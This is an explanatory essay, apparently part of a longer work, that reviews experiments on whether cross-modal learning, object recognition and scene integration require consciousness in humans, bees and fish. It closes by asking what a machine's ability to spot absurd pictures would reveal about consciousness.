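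An animal that can do one of these things may be unable to do the others, and the human evidence about awareness differs for each. Weighting two senses seems not to require awareness of both, since flashes that people do not see still slightly shift where a sound seems to come from. Researchers disagree about whether people can learn new pairings without awareness. There appears to be no human evidence on whether cross-modal recognition requires awareness, although it has produced some of the most impressive results in animals.

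### Pairing hidden names with hidden professions

Birch proposes that conscious perception makes it easier to learn pairings across the senses. Global workspace theory, at least in its original form, implies the stronger claim that people can learn such a pairing only if at least one of the two stimuli is conscious. The hidden digits used by Faivre and colleagues do not test this, because people have connected the written 6 with the spoken "six" since childhood. The neuroscientist Wolf Singer has suggested that only new combinations might depend on consciousness.

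*Prevailing theories of consciousness are challenged by novel cross-modal associations* (Scott, Samaha and colleagues, 2018) reports five experiments on new combinations. In the third, the most important, headphones played a man's name too quietly for participants to make out. A profession then appeared on the screen in pale grey letters, with a high-contrast mask before and after it. A second name and profession followed. One profession was creative, such as pianist, and the other was not, such as accountant. Participants received each pair twice.

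Participants then heard one of the two names clearly, ignored it, and classified one of the two professions as creative or uncreative as fast as they could. On half of the trials they heard the name that had accompanied that profession, and on the other half they heard the other name. If people had learned nothing from the hidden pairs, the choice of name should not have mattered.

People were *slower* when the name and the profession belonged together, both when the two words were spoken (the first experiment) and when they were written (the second). A Bayes factor above 1 in this table favours a difference between matching and mismatching pairs.

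| Experiment | First stimulus | Second stimulus | People analysed | p | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Quiet spoken name | Quiet spoken profession | 58 | 0.007 | 6.9 |
| 2 | Masked written name | Masked written profession | 55 | 0.010 | 5.9 |
| 3 | Quiet spoken name | Masked written profession | 60 | 0.013 | 6.3 |
| 4 | Audible spoken name | Visible written profession | 57 | 0.83 | 0.66 |
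| 5 | Quiet tones | Masked symbols | 52 | 0.029 (one-tailed) | 2.05 |

The differences were small, about 14 milliseconds in the first experiment. Scott and colleagues suggest that the name prepares the response that goes with its profession, such as pressing the "creative" key. Because the profession comes several hundred milliseconds later, the brain suppresses that response in the meantime. If the response turns out to be the right one, the person has to overcome the suppression, which slows them down. Other researchers had found slowing of 11 to 19 milliseconds with similar delays between visual stimuli. Scott and colleagues proposed this explanation after seeing the first result, since the study they had used to estimate the likely size of the effect had found people about 50 milliseconds *faster* with related pairs. But people were again slower with related pairs in the later experiments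 with hidden stimuli, which would be unlikely if the first result were a fluke.

The experiment doesn't show that participants formed a memory of the specific pair. The mismatching name had always accompanied a profession that needed the opposite answer, so someone who had linked "Mike" only with creative jobs, or only with a particular key, would have produced the same result as someone who had linked "Mike" with "pianist". Any of these links would still connect a sound with something the person had read, so the problem for global workspace theory remains.

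Alternatively, the link in the third experiment may not have crossed the senses. Skilled readers automatically convert written words into sounds, so the brain may have linked the sound of "Mike" to the sound of the hidden word "pianist" rather than to its written form. To exclude this, Scott and colleagues ran a fifth experiment, replacing the names with sequences of four tones and the professions with rows of brackets, dashes and similar symbols, which participants classified as symmetrical or asymmetrical. Participants were again slower with matching pairs, but this result is the weakest of those from the experiments with hidden stimuli. Its p-value of 0.029 comes from a one-tailed test, which is defensible because the earlier experiments had set the expected direction, but a two-tailed test would give about 0.058. The Bayes factor of 2.05 is inconclusive by the usual convention.

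### Hearing a sound without recognising a name

Scott and colleagues set the level of each stimulus separately for each person. For the written words, participants judged whether a hidden string of letters was a word, then said whether they had some confidence or were guessing. The experimenters shortened the display until the person said "guess" six times in a row. The letters were so pale that the display could still average 178 milliseconds in the third experiment, several times longer than in most masking studies. For the spoken words, the experimenters lowered the volume until the person could not make out a word for six trials in a row. After the hidden pairs in each main trial, participants said whether they had seen or heard a word. If they reported one that resembled a hidden word, the experimenters discarded the trial and made the stimulus harder to perceive from then on.

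This procedure largely meets Michel's demand that hidden stimuli be strong enough to give unconscious processing a fair chance. It also makes the stimuli more likely to be partly conscious. Birch, who credits the point to the philosopher Nick Shea, objects that participants may have consciously heard a sound without recognising it as a name. They would then truthfully say they had heard no word. The objection is serious for the third experiment, because the quiet names seem to have been the only sound in the headphones during the hidden part of the trial. In the first experiment, a clear voice was also counting in the other ear.

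The objection works only if the listener consciously heard some difference between the names, such as a hum at the start of "Mike" and a pop at the start of "Paul". Each trial included two names that she had to connect with different professions, and she could not have known which went with which if both had sounded like the same murmur. Hearing such a difference is plausible at a volume just below the point where words become intelligible. The result would then be compatible with global workspace theory, because the sound would have been conscious.

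The same doubt applies to the written professions, though Birch does not raise it. A person can see pale marks on a screen without knowing whether they form a word. Scott and colleagues chose confidence ratings to find out whether people consciously *knew* what the words were. They repeated the analysis after excluding every trial on which the participant thought there had been any word, and the result of the third experiment barely changed (a Bayes factor of 6.2). But this stricter analysis would still include trials on which someone heard a noise and did not take it for a word.

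Birch's objection is much weaker against the experiment with tones and symbols. Participants didn't have to recognise anything, only say whether they had heard any tone sequences or seen any symbol sequences. A person who heard faint tones should have answered yes, unless she caught only one tone and didn't count it as a sequence. Scott and colleagues discarded the trials with a yes answer and excluded five people who perceived the stimuli on more than a quarter of trials. This experiment therefore has the better check on awareness, but its statistical evidence is weaker than that of the other experiment, whose check partly aware people could pass.

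Repeating the third experiment with some trials that have no hidden name could settle much of this. After each trial, participants would say whether there had been any sound and which of two recordings it resembled. The experimenters could then calculate d′ for both questions. This would show whether listeners who denied hearing a word had heard something else. It would not satisfy Scott and colleagues, who point out that global workspace theory allows correct guesses without awareness.

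If the result holds up, global workspace theory could be revised to allow information to pass between a few systems without a full broadcast. Scott and colleagues think this would weaken the theory. According to the theory, people can report conscious information because it is available everywhere. If unconscious information can also travel from hearing to sight, the theory needs a new explanation for why it does not reach the systems that produce reports.

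A more modest position is that people can learn such pairings without awareness but learn them better with it, which is all Birch's hypothesis requires. The fourth experiment tested this directly, using names that people could hear and professions that they could see. Scott and colleagues expected a larger effect, but the result was inconclusive (a Bayes factor of 0.66). People classified the professions faster than in the third experiment but made more mistakes (12.5% against 8%), probably because they remembered the pairs and tried to guess which profession was coming. Half of the names were misleading, so guessing often led to errors. Reaction times were a poor measure of learning once people knew what they had learned. A better comparison would use a measure that works the same way with and without awareness, such as how many exposures people need before they choose the right partner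 for a name.

### Tones and smells during sleep

Another way to remove awareness is to test people while they sleep. Arzi and colleagues (2012) played one-second tones to sleeping volunteers and released a smell a short time after each tone. One tone came before pleasant smells (deodorant or shampoo) and the other before unpleasant ones (rotten fish or carrion). People take larger sniffs of pleasant smells than of unpleasant ones even while asleep, so the experimenters could test for learning without waking anyone, by playing a tone with no smell on some trials and measuring the sniff.

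The sleepers' next breath through the nose was about 2% larger than usual after a tone that had preceded a pleasant smell, and about 6% smaller after a tone that had preceded an unpleasant one. This analysis included only 20 people and excluded all data from after a person's first sign of waking near a pairing. The difference was still present the next morning, when the volunteers were awake and said they knew nothing about any tones or smells in the night. Ten people who had slept without the training sniffed equally after both tones.

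This is new learning between two senses, and it can't have depended on a deliberate strategy. But Scott and colleagues point out that sleep does not rule out conscious experience, which occurs in rapid eye movement (REM) sleep, the stage known for vivid dreams, and in other stages. Nobody could ask the sleepers what they were experiencing when the tones played, and because people forget most of their dreams, the sleepers' denials the next morning are weak evidence. The scalp electrodes might also have missed a brief awakening in a small part of the brain.

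For dreaming to explain the learning, however, the tone or the smell would have had to enter the dream. The difference between responses to the two tones was larger in REM sleep (0.18 of a normal breath) than in the other stages (0.05), as one might expect if dreams helped. But only six people provided the REM data, and sleepers also responded more strongly to the smells during REM, so learning may have been easier to detect then. And only people trained outside REM still showed the difference in the morning. Smell signals also reach the cortex without passing through the thalamus, unlike signals from the other senses, so people might be able to learn about smells in their sleep but not about pictures.

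Together, the two studies make learning new pairings across the senses a poor test of consciousness by itself, though neither proves that people can learn them with no awareness at all. An animal that learns to expect a smell after a tone has done something that sleeping people also do, and a critic need not accept that the sleepers were conscious of the tone or the smell.

### Cubes and spheres in the light and in the dark

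Recognition across the senses seems more demanding, because the animal has to respond correctly to an object it has never encountered through that sense. In *Bumble bees display cross-modal object recognition between visual and tactile senses*, Solvi, Gutierrez Al-Khudhairy and Chittka (2020) tested this with cubes and spheres.

The experimenters trained some bees in the light, with the objects inside closed petri dishes so that the bees could see but not touch them, according to Scientific American. One shape came with sugar water and the other with bitter quinine, according to Queen Mary University of London's *Bumblebees can experience an object using one sense and later recognise it*. The experimenters then tested these bees in darkness, where they could touch the objects but not see them. They trained other bees by touch in the dark and tested them in the light with the objects out of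 reach. Bees in both groups could still tell the shapes apart.

Solvi and colleagues conclude that bumblebees have internal representations of shape that are not tied to either sense. *Cross-modal sensory transfer*, a commentary in the same issue of *Science*, notes that researchers had thought only vertebrates could transfer information between senses. BBC Science Focus' *When bees can't see, the humble bumble can make do* lists primates, rats and dolphins among those vertebrates.

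They also include the elephantnose fish, *Gnathonemus petersii*, which lives in dark African streams. It produces weak electric pulses and senses how nearby objects distort the field around its body. In *Cross-modal object recognition and dynamic weighting of sensory inputs in a fish*, Schumacher, Burt De Perera and colleagues (2016) trained fish to tell a sphere from a cuboid using only sight or only the electric sense. To make the fish rely on vision alone, the experimenters used objects with the same electrical properties as the water. When tested with the sense they had not used in training, the fish could still tell the objects apart. The study used only ten fish, but they behaved almost identically, one of the researchers told Informationsdienst Wissenschaft, a German science news service.

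The fish also gave more weight to whichever sense was more reliable at the time. There is a standard formula for the best weights. If a fish's visual estimates of some property vary with a standard deviation of v and its electrical estimates with a standard deviation of e, the weight on vision that gives the smallest average error is

e² / (v² + e²).

When vision and the electric sense are equally reliable, each should get a weight of one half. The electric sense works only at short range, so its estimates get worse as an object moves away. Once their standard deviation is twice that of the visual estimates, vision should get a weight of 4/5. A fish that follows this rule is using its senses efficiently, but so is a person who hears a sound as closer to a flash than it really was. Adjusting the weights therefore adds little to the case for fish consciousness, and recognition has to be judged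 separately.

### How an animal could succeed without a general idea of shape

An animal might simply prefer one of the shapes, as bees did in an experiment that Harrap, Lawson, Whitney and Rands (2019) describe in *Cross-modal transfer in visual and nonvisual cues in bumblebees*. The bees learned visual patterns and then encountered patterns of warm and cool spots. They favoured the circle of warm spots whichever visual pattern they had learned. If the experimenters had trained every bee to prefer circles, this would have looked like recognition across the senses. Experimenters can avoid this mistake by training half of the animals on each shape and checking that the two groups choose differently.

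The animals might also use a cue other than shape. A bee that crawls over an object can leave a scent on it, and a fish can use any light that remains in a supposedly dark tank. Experimenters can exclude such cues by using fresh copies of the objects in the test, changing their positions and filming in infrared light.

Some cues are part of the object but much simpler than its shape. A cube has edges that a bee can both see and feel, whereas a sphere has none. A bee that had learned to associate edges with sugar would pass the test without representing a cube. For a fish, one object might look larger and also disturb the electric field more, so "choose the bigger signal" would work in both senses. Varying size and material from trial to trial would make that rule unreliable. To prevent success based on the presence of edges alone, experimenters could use two shapes with the same number and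 sharpness of edges in different arrangements.

Movement could also provide a cue common to both senses. Skeels, von der Emde and Burt de Perera (2023), in *Weakly electric fish use self-generated motion to discriminate object shape*, studied how the same species uses its own movements to tell shapes apart. If a fish swims around a cuboid in a characteristic way whether it sees it or senses it electrically, it might recognise its own path. Experimenters could test this by letting the fish approach from only one direction in training and from a different one in the test.

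In *Bumblebees distinguish floral scent patterns*, Lawson, Chittka, Whitney and Rands (2018) trained bees to associate scented holes arranged in a cross or a circle with a reward. The bees afterwards preferred visual patterns with the same arrangement. The researchers considered whether the bees had built up a representation of the shape by tracing the scented pattern step by step, as a person runs her fingers over an object in a bag. But when they watched the bees learning, they saw reason to doubt that the bees explored the whole pattern this way.

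Bees could learn the warm patterns and the visual patterns separately, so they could evidently perceive both, but the learning did not transfer in either direction. This suggests that bees do not have one general store of shapes that every sense can use. Harrap and colleagues suggest that the layout of the bee's brain may explain why scent patterns transfer to vision and warm ones do not. If so, bees may have connections between certain senses, each for a limited range of patterns.

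Such connections could be innate, or an animal could learn them in ordinary life. A bee that has often walked on edges while looking at them may have linked the sight of an edge with its feel long before the experiment. Seeing a cube would then call up the feel of one by association. Ruling out such learning would require testing animals that had never seen and touched anything at the same time.

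In the seventeenth century, the philosopher William Molyneux asked whether someone born blind, who could tell a cube from a sphere by touch, would recognise the shapes by sight after gaining vision. *Old and new versions of the Molyneux question* (2024) reviews attempts to answer this, including a study by Held and colleagues of five people in nearly that position, who had recently been treated for congenital blindness. They saw or felt a sample object and then tried to pick it out from others. They needed some learning before they could match what they saw to what they had felt, although according to Scientific American they did not seem to be starting completely from scratch.

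These people were conscious of what they saw and what they felt, but at first they could not reliably connect the two. Experiencing an object in both senses is evidently not enough to recognise it across them. Recognition also requires a mapping between the senses, which these people lacked. An animal that fails the test may lack this mapping too, so its failure would not be evidence that it has no experiences. An animal that succeeds must have the mapping, but its success does not show whether the mapping works only on conscious information.

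### The missing human experiment

Even if experimenters ran every control described above, a critic could still say that bees transfer shapes from sight to touch unconsciously. With trace conditioning or rapid reversal learning, Birch can reply that people fail at the same task when they are unaware of the relevant stimuli. There appears to be no such human result for recognising objects across the senses. People do it consciously in everyday life, but they may not need to, since they can do many other things both with and without awareness.

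The experiment would not be hard to design. Participants would see a masked picture of an unfamiliar solid object, report seeing nothing, and then choose between two objects by touch. On other trials they would choose between two pictures, to check that they had still taken in usable visual information from the masked one. If they did better than chance with the pictures but not by touch, that would be some reason to think that transferring a shape between the senses needs awareness. The two choices would have to be equally easy when the picture is clearly visible, since otherwise the harder one might fail first just because the signal is weak. If people also did better than chance by touch, the bees' performance would be little evidence as to whether bees are conscious.

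Birch suggests looking for a way to mask the stimuli in bees too, to test whether transfer between the senses disappears. He is tentative about what such transfer implies, because researchers do not yet know which kinds of cross-modal learning benefit from consciousness in people. Solvi told Queen Mary University of London that the results do not mean bees experience the world as we do, only that more goes on in their heads than people had assumed.

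## Judging whether things belong together

Anyone who sees a chessboard in an oven knows at once that something is wrong. Neither the board nor the oven is odd by itself, so the viewer has to recognise both and relate them, using what she knows about kitchens. A bee that learns a cube by sight and then picks it out by touch only has to recognise the same object through a different sense.

If people need consciousness to bring such separate pieces of information together, they should be unable to tell whether things belong together in a picture they do not consciously see. A 2011 experiment seemed to show that they can. Later attempts to reproduce the result failed, and most of the newer evidence suggests that they cannot, though much of it consists of failures to find an effect.

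### How far apart the pieces are

By 2014, researchers had reported so many kinds of integration without awareness that it was hard to maintain that all integration needs consciousness. Mudrik and colleagues suggested that what matters is the distance between the pieces. An integration window is the greatest distance across which the brain can combine two things, and on their hypothesis the windows are smaller for stimuli that people do not consciously perceive. The distance can be of four kinds:

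- **Space.** Imagine four tilted bars in a row. Both outer bars and one inner bar lean 45° to the right, and the other inner bar leans 45° to the left. The average tilt of the inner pair is 0°, but the average of all four is (45 + 45 + 45 − 45)/4 = 22.5°. The hypothesis predicts that unseen bars will affect later perception as if their average were 0°, and seen bars as if it were 22.5°.
- **Time.** To see movement in a series of still images, the brain has to join each image to the one before. When experimenters varied the timing, the longest gap that the brain could bridge was shorter for unseen images than for seen ones.
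- **Number of senses.** Matching a written 6 with a spoken "six" involves two senses. Connecting the sight, sound and smell of frying onions involves three.
- **Depth of meaning.** Two street signs go together because they are the same kind of thing. A sign pointing in several directions and a puzzled face go together only for a viewer who works out that the person doesn't know which way to go.

Familiarity also affects what people can connect unconsciously. In one study, hidden chess positions influenced expert players' later responses, depending on whether the king was under attack, but had no such effect on novices. Mudrik and colleagues suggest that people need consciousness to form a connection but can later use that connection unconsciously. A test for animals would therefore have to use combinations that are new to the animal.

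They also reject the argument that, because some integration happens without consciousness, consciousness plays no part in integration. Snakes move without legs, but that doesn't mean legs play no part in movement.

Mudrik and Faivre revisited the hypothesis with colleagues seven years later in *Windows of Integration Hypothesis Revisited* (Hirschhorn, Kahane et al., 2021). They separate the claim that unconscious integration occurs across small windows from the claim that it fails across large ones, and they found many studies that support the first. For example, people respond differently after the hidden words "pear" and "orange" than after "pear" and "hammer".

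To test the second claim, an experiment has to vary only the size of the window, and few have done so. One used a shape that could be either a B or a 13. People were more likely to call it 13 when it appeared with a hidden 12 and 14, and more likely to call it B when it appeared with a hidden A and C. Hidden letters that would have formed a word with the shape had no such effect. So an unseen context could bias people towards a number or a letter, but not towards a particular word.

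The results for space and time are less consistent. Unconscious integration usually succeeds across less than 3° of the visual field, about the width of two fingers at arm's length. Beyond 4° the results are mixed, though one study found integration across 12.6° when people missed the stimulus because they were attending to something else. For time, one study found that the brain combined hidden words only across short intervals, while another found brain responses to a break in a series of unseen images across 3.3 seconds. With a window of 96 milliseconds, people unconsciously combined two arrows but not two words.

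Hirschhorn and colleagues suggest that depth of meaning is the primary factor, and that the brain can combine unseen things over longer times and distances when the relation between them is simple. This fits the results, but the hypothesis is hard to refute because nobody has an independent measure of depth. A defender can call a relation shallow when an experiment finds an effect and deep when it does not. Hirschhorn and colleagues also accept each study's interpretation of its own results without checking the statistics, which is a weakness in a field where some of the best-known results have failed to replicate.

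### The watermelon and the basketball player

Mudrik, Breska and colleagues (2011), in *Integration without awareness*, used continuous flash suppression to hide pictures of people doing ordinary or absurd things. A woman put either food or a chessboard in an oven, and a player held either a basketball or a watermelon. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Psychologists Discover We've Been Underestimating the Unconscious Mind*, 18 people took part. The experimenters raised the picture's contrast over several seconds, and participants pressed a button to show which side it was on as soon as they could tell.

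Participants responded sooner to the absurd scenes. Mudrik proposed at the time that the brain unconsciously relates the object to its surroundings, finds that the result makes no sense, and then uses consciousness to deal with it.

Mudrik and Koch (2013), in *Differential processing of invisible congruent and incongruent scenes*, found a similar effect without using breakthrough times. They briefly showed a masked picture of a normal or absurd scene, such as a man pouring coffee into a mug or into a roll of toilet paper. People then judged whether a second, visible picture made sense, and were slower when the hidden scene had been absurd.

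Even if both effects were real, the brain may not have noticed that a watermelon doesn't belong in a basketball game. Mudrik and Koch themselves proposed a simpler explanation in a 2014 paper with Faivre. The rough impression of a basketball game may make a large green object harder to identify, and an unidentified object may attract more attention to the scene. In that case, the brain would not have recognised the watermelon, let alone found it out of place.

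Neither effect has held up. In 2016, Moors, Boelens and others reported three experiments on breakthrough times for such scenes. They used Bayesian statistics and tried to rule out simple visual differences between the pictures as the cause of the original result. They found no convincing evidence that absurd scenes become visible sooner. Two years later, Mudrik herself and Biderman repeated the experiment with masked pictures and found evidence against an effect. People did take longer over absurd scenes that they saw briefly but consciously.

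Brain imaging gave a similar result. *Imaging Object-Scene Integration in Visible and Invisible Natural Scenes* found that several areas, including the side of the visual cortex and the prefrontal cortex, responded differently to normal and absurd scenes when people could see them. It found no evidence of a difference when masks hid the scenes. By 2022, Mudrik and Deouell had concluded that there was no robust neural evidence that the brain integrates scenes without awareness, although there was some initial support for unconscious processing of single objects and words.

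### Why appearing sooner does not show unconscious processing

The 2011 experiment relied on breakthrough times, which depend partly on how readily people respond. Alais, Coorey and colleagues (2024) also point out, in *A new 'CFS tracking' paradigm reveals uniform suppression depth*, that researchers had measured how strong a hidden image must be before it appears, but not how weak a visible one must become before it disappears. Both measurements are needed to know how strongly the flashing patterns suppress an image.

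In their method, the contrast of a visible image falls until the participant reports that it has gone. It then rises until she reports that it is back, and the cycle repeats. The depth of suppression is

depth = contrast at which the image appears − contrast at which it disappears,

with contrast in decibels, a scale on which equal steps multiply the contrast by equal amounts. On the usual scale for contrast, 20 decibels is a factor of ten.

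Eighteen people did this with faces, objects, striped patterns, circular or radial patterns, and scrambled images. As in earlier work, some kinds of image appeared at lower contrast than others, and faces and scrambled images differed by 5.3 decibels. But the images that appeared at lower contrast also stayed visible down to a lower contrast, by almost the same amount. The average depth therefore varied little, from 14.35 decibels for faces to 14.88 for striped patterns, and the evidence was about 20 to 1 in favour of no difference between image types.

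A face may appear sooner because faces are easier to see at any contrast, not because the brain identified it while it was hidden. Similarly, a tall person's head comes out of the water first when a swimming pool drains and goes under last when the pool fills again because the person is tall, not because the water has less effect on tall people.

The figure of about 15 decibels for suppression depends on how fast the contrast changed. It was 9.6 when the contrast changed slowly and 19.0 when it changed fast. Alais and colleagues also estimate that the time participants take to respond adds about 4.2 decibels. Neither effect matters much for comparing kinds of image, unless people respond faster to some kinds than to others.

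Alais and colleagues did not compare normal scenes with absurd ones, though they recommend doing so. Their results do not prove that the brain ignores the meaning of hidden pictures, but anyone who wants to use breakthrough times as evidence of unconscious analysis now has to measure the other threshold too.

### Using a hidden scene to identify an object

The scene experiments hid both the object and its surroundings. In everyday life, people more often see an object and use the setting to work out what it is. A yellow ball hanging from a tree is probably a lemon, but on a table it could be a tennis ball. In *Awareness is needed for contextual effects in ambiguous object recognition*, Tal, Sar-Shalom and colleagues (2024) kept the object visible and hid only the setting.

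The experimenters blurred pictures of objects with similar outlines, such as a fish and a leaf, until people could easily confuse them. In the first experiment, a blurred object appeared for 183 milliseconds. For 33 of those milliseconds, it appeared on a scene that suited one of the two interpretations, such as a coral reef or a tree. Participants chose between "fish" and "leaf", then rated how well they had seen the scene. The scene lasted the same time in every trial, and the experimenters made it visible or invisible by changing the order of the masks and blank screens around it.

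People who saw the scene tended to choose the object that belonged in it, but scenes that people did not see had no reliable influence on their choices. Two further experiments, in which the scene came before the object or slightly after it, had the same result. In all, 137 people took part.

This result is stronger than the failure to reproduce the breakthrough effect, because the same task with the same exposure gave a clear effect when people were aware of the scene. But the hidden scenes may have left too weak a signal to produce that effect. In the first experiment, participants shown hidden scenes reported seeing something of the scene on only about 3% of trials, so the masks were very effective. Nothing in the main task shows that the brain registered what a hidden scene was, such as a reef.

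The experiment with B and 13 provides a partial answer. Hidden numbers and letters affected how people classified a visible shape, so unconscious context can influence recognition in at least one such task. But a 12 is a small, simple and very familiar shape, while a scene is a large photograph full of detail, and masking may destroy more of what matters in a photograph. A better comparison would use the same hidden scene for two tasks. The scene might speed up a simple judgement about a later picture, such as whether it was taken indoors or outdoors, without influencing whether people see a fish or a leaf.

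### Cameras, tripods, fireworks and chewing gum

In *Object relations are processed with, but not without, awareness*, Palgi, Bester-Arest and colleagues (2025) removed the background scene and presented two objects side by side. The objects were either related, such as a camera and a tripod, or unrelated, such as fireworks and chewing gum.

In the first two experiments, a pair of objects flashed for 33 milliseconds, three times in a row, with masks before and after it. A second pair then gradually appeared, and participants said as quickly as they could whether its objects were related. A trial was congruent if both pairs contained related objects or both contained unrelated objects. A camera and tripod followed by a mirror and comb would be congruent, even though the pairs have nothing else in common. Faster responses on congruent trials would be evidence that participants had registered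 whether the objects in the first pair were related.

When the first pair was visible, responses averaged 1419 milliseconds on congruent trials and 1583 on incongruent ones. When a mask followed it almost immediately and people reported seeing nothing, the averages were 1415 and 1414. The Bayes factor for this masked condition was 0.029, meaning the data were about 34 times more likely if congruence had no effect than if it had one.

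Part of the advantage with visible pairs may come from preparing an answer. Someone who has just seen a camera and a tripod may already have "related" in mind and a finger ready to press that key. The remaining experiments avoid this problem by presenting a single pair and recording electrical activity from the scalp (EEG). They measured the N400, a negative wave that occurs about 400 milliseconds after a stimulus and is usually larger when the stimulus does not fit the meaning of its context.

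| Experiment | People | Pair | Measure | Result | Bayes factor for an effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | Visible | Response time | 164 ms faster when congruent | Over 10¹⁷ |
| 2 | 25 | Hidden | Response time | 1 ms slower when congruent | 0.029 |
| 3 | 24 | Hidden | N400 | No reliable difference | 0.62 |
| 4 | 45 | Hidden, weaker masking | N400 | No reliable difference | 0.082 |
| 5 | 12 | Visible | N400 | Larger for unrelated objects | 70 |

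The third experiment is inconclusive by itself. The fourth is much better evidence, because Palgi and colleagues made an unconscious effect easier to find. They used the most strongly related and most clearly unrelated pairs, removed the first mask and tested nearly twice as many people. The average brain responses to related and unrelated pairs were still almost identical.

They also trained a computer program to tell from the activity at all 64 electrodes whether a pair was related. It succeeded when people saw the pairs, from about half a second after they appeared, but not when the pairs were hidden. The program may have succeeded with visible pairs by detecting which finger the person was about to move, since each participant used one finger for "related" and another for "unrelated". The N400 difference does not depend on this program.

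One result from the fourth experiment complicates the interpretation. On trials where people reported seeing nothing, they also had to guess whether the objects were related, and their guesses were slightly but reliably better than chance (mean d′ = 0.12, Bayes factor = 13.9). In a separate test, they could not tell whether pictures were upright or upside down (d′ = −0.004), a judgement that should be easier for anyone who glimpsed even one of the objects.

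Taken at face value, this means that participants picked up some information about the relation, even though the brain recordings did not detect it. If so, "not without awareness" is too strong. But the measures of guessing are not quite consistent. An observer with no preference for either answer and a d′ of 0.12 would be right about 52% of the time, but these participants averaged 49%. A preference for one answer, or unequal numbers of the two kinds of trial, may explain the gap. The effect is too small and odd to show that people relate objects unconsciously, but anyone repeating the study should check for it.

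A more serious weakness, which Palgi and colleagues acknowledge, is that they did not show that the brain processed anything about the hidden pictures. It may have identified the camera and the tripod but failed to relate them, or it may have identified neither. Two objects shown together compete, so each evokes a weaker response than it would alone, and masking weakens the responses further. The pictures also spanned about 7° of the visual field, more than twice the distance across which unconscious integration usually succeeds, and participants had never seen them before. According to the windows hypothesis, both the size and the novelty should make unconscious integration harder.

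If a hidden camera made people faster at recognising a visible camera, while a hidden camera and tripod still had no effect on judgements of relatedness, the failure would be in relating the objects rather than recognising them. Until someone finds such a difference, the experiments show only that people relate objects much better when they see them, and they might also recognise the objects much better.

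### A pattern that takes several seconds to notice

In all these experiments, the context appeared with the object or within a fraction of a second of it. In 2009, Bekinschtein and colleagues devised a test that depends on context over a longer period. Participants hear groups of five short sounds, each group lasting less than a second. In some groups all five are the same (AAAAA), and in others the last one differs (AAAAB).

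In one part of the session, nearly all groups are AAAAB and a few are AAAAA. The B is a *local* change because it differs from the sounds just before it. The rare AAAAA contains no local change, but it breaks the *global* pattern. To notice this, a listener has to learn that groups normally end in B, remember this across several groups, and compare the latest group with it.

Local changes produced an early response in the auditory cortex even when people were busy with a visual task. Breaks in the global pattern produced a later, more widespread response, but only when people were paying attention and aware of the breaks. Bekinschtein and colleagues also tested eight patients who could not communicate, and found the later response only in those whom clinicians judged conscious.

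The human evidence concerns awareness of the pattern rather than of the sounds. Someone absorbed in a visual task may hear every beep and not notice that the groups usually end in B. The absence of a global response therefore does not show that a patient hears nothing, and Bekinschtein and colleagues accept that conscious people can lack the response. Its presence should be more informative if no simpler process can produce it.

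Tzovara and colleagues reported in 2015 that the brains of some patients in a coma distinguished rare groups from usual ones. Naccache and colleagues questioned whether those brains were following the sequences or only simpler statistics of the sounds. Suppose that 80% of groups end in B in one part of the session and 20% in another, so that B makes up 16% of all sounds in the first part and 4% in the second. A brain that responds more to rarer sounds would react more strongly to B in the second part, even if it did not represent the groups of five. This does not explain a strong response to a rare AAAAA, because the unexpected final A is the most common sound in the session. Such a response is therefore better evidence that the listener follows the pattern. Hirschhorn and colleagues count the local responses as good evidence of unconscious integration and treat the global ones as still in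 dispute.

The test measures a brain response, so the listener does not have to do anything. That is an advantage with paralysed patients, but an animal version would need recordings of the animal's brain and evidence that the animal's response means the same thing as a person's.

### Search displays that people do not recognise

People can also benefit from a context without noticing it. In a 1998 experiment by Chun and Jiang, participants looked for a T among many Ls and reported which way it was turned. Some arrangements recurred, with the T always in the same place, while others were new. After several repetitions, people found the T faster in the recurring arrangements than in the new ones. Afterwards, they seemed unable to tell which arrangements they had seen before. Psychologists call this effect contextual cueing.

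The arrangement of the Ls guides where the observer looks, so this is a clear case of context sensitivity. People can evidently use a relation without knowing about it. But every letter was in plain view, so in Mudrik and colleagues' terms the integration is implicit, not unconscious. An animal that finds food faster among familiar landmarks might be doing the same thing, so its success would not show that it judges things to belong together.

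Researchers also dispute whether people are really unaware of the repetition. The recognition tests were often very short. Suppose that 16 people each classify 24 displays as old or new, each with a true accuracy of 55%. The group gives 384 answers, so its average has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points. That average must reach about 55% to differ significantly from chance, so in about half of such experiments researchers would miss the group's knowledge and report that people recognised nothing.

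Vadillo, Konstantinidis and Shanks pooled the results of many such tests in 2016. Most of the tests had found nothing significant on their own, but together they showed that people recognise repeated displays slightly more often than chance. That makes it unsafe to call the learning unconscious. But the result doesn't show that people use what they recognise, since someone could find a display vaguely familiar without knowing where its T is. A more direct test of the relevant knowledge is to remove the T from a display and ask people to point to where it would be.

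### Asking a machine what is wrong with a picture

In 2011, Koch and Giulio Tononi, who created integrated information theory, proposed a test for machines in *Scientific American*. An examiner shows the machine an ordinary or doctored photograph and asks whether it makes sense. They reasoned that a conscious viewer takes in a scene as a whole and sees how its parts fit together, whereas a program that recognises objects one at a time does not.

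In the example of the woman with the chessboard, a program that labels objects might correctly list "woman, oven, chessboard". But the same labels fit a photograph of a woman cooking with a chessboard on the table behind her. The program could look up how often ovens and chessboards occur together, but rare combinations often make sense. If 2,000 in a million photographs contain an oven and 1,000 contain a chessboard, only two would be expected to contain both by chance. To pass the test, the machine has to use the board's position inside the oven, the woman's action, and the fact that ovens heat what people put in them.

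The proposal assumed that people can do this only consciously. Experiments by Mudrik and her colleagues in 2011 and 2013 challenged this, and Koch was an author of the second. Neither result has held up, so the assumption is more defensible now than it was in 2013, although there is still doubt about whether hidden pictures leave enough of a signal.

The evidence against the assumption about machines is stronger. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, a language model that accepts pictures, includes a photograph of a man ironing clothes on a moving taxi. When the model was asked what was unusual about the photograph, its output described exactly that. The photograph was already on the internet, so similar captions in the training data may have helped. But the task is the one Koch and Tononi described.

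Performance was still uneven two years later. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo and colleagues (2025) made small changes to images of familiar things, such as adding a fourth stripe to a three-striped logo. The models they tested counted correctly on only about 17% of such questions on average, often answering as if the image were unaltered. So a model could explain an absurd scene and still miss a change to a familiar object. Newer models may well do better, but a higher score would not make the test more informative about consciousness.

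If passing the test showed that a machine is conscious, the GPT-4 example would be at least some evidence of experience. Koch and Tononi's own theory gives a reason not to treat it as evidence, because the theory ties consciousness to a system's physical organisation rather than its behaviour. Mudrik and colleagues explain that, on this theory, a network in which signals travel only forwards could combine information without any experience. They think brains are unlikely to work this way because it is so inefficient, but engineers can build machines that do. Tononi and Koch have also argued that a conventional digital computer would have hardly any integrated information, whatever program it ran.

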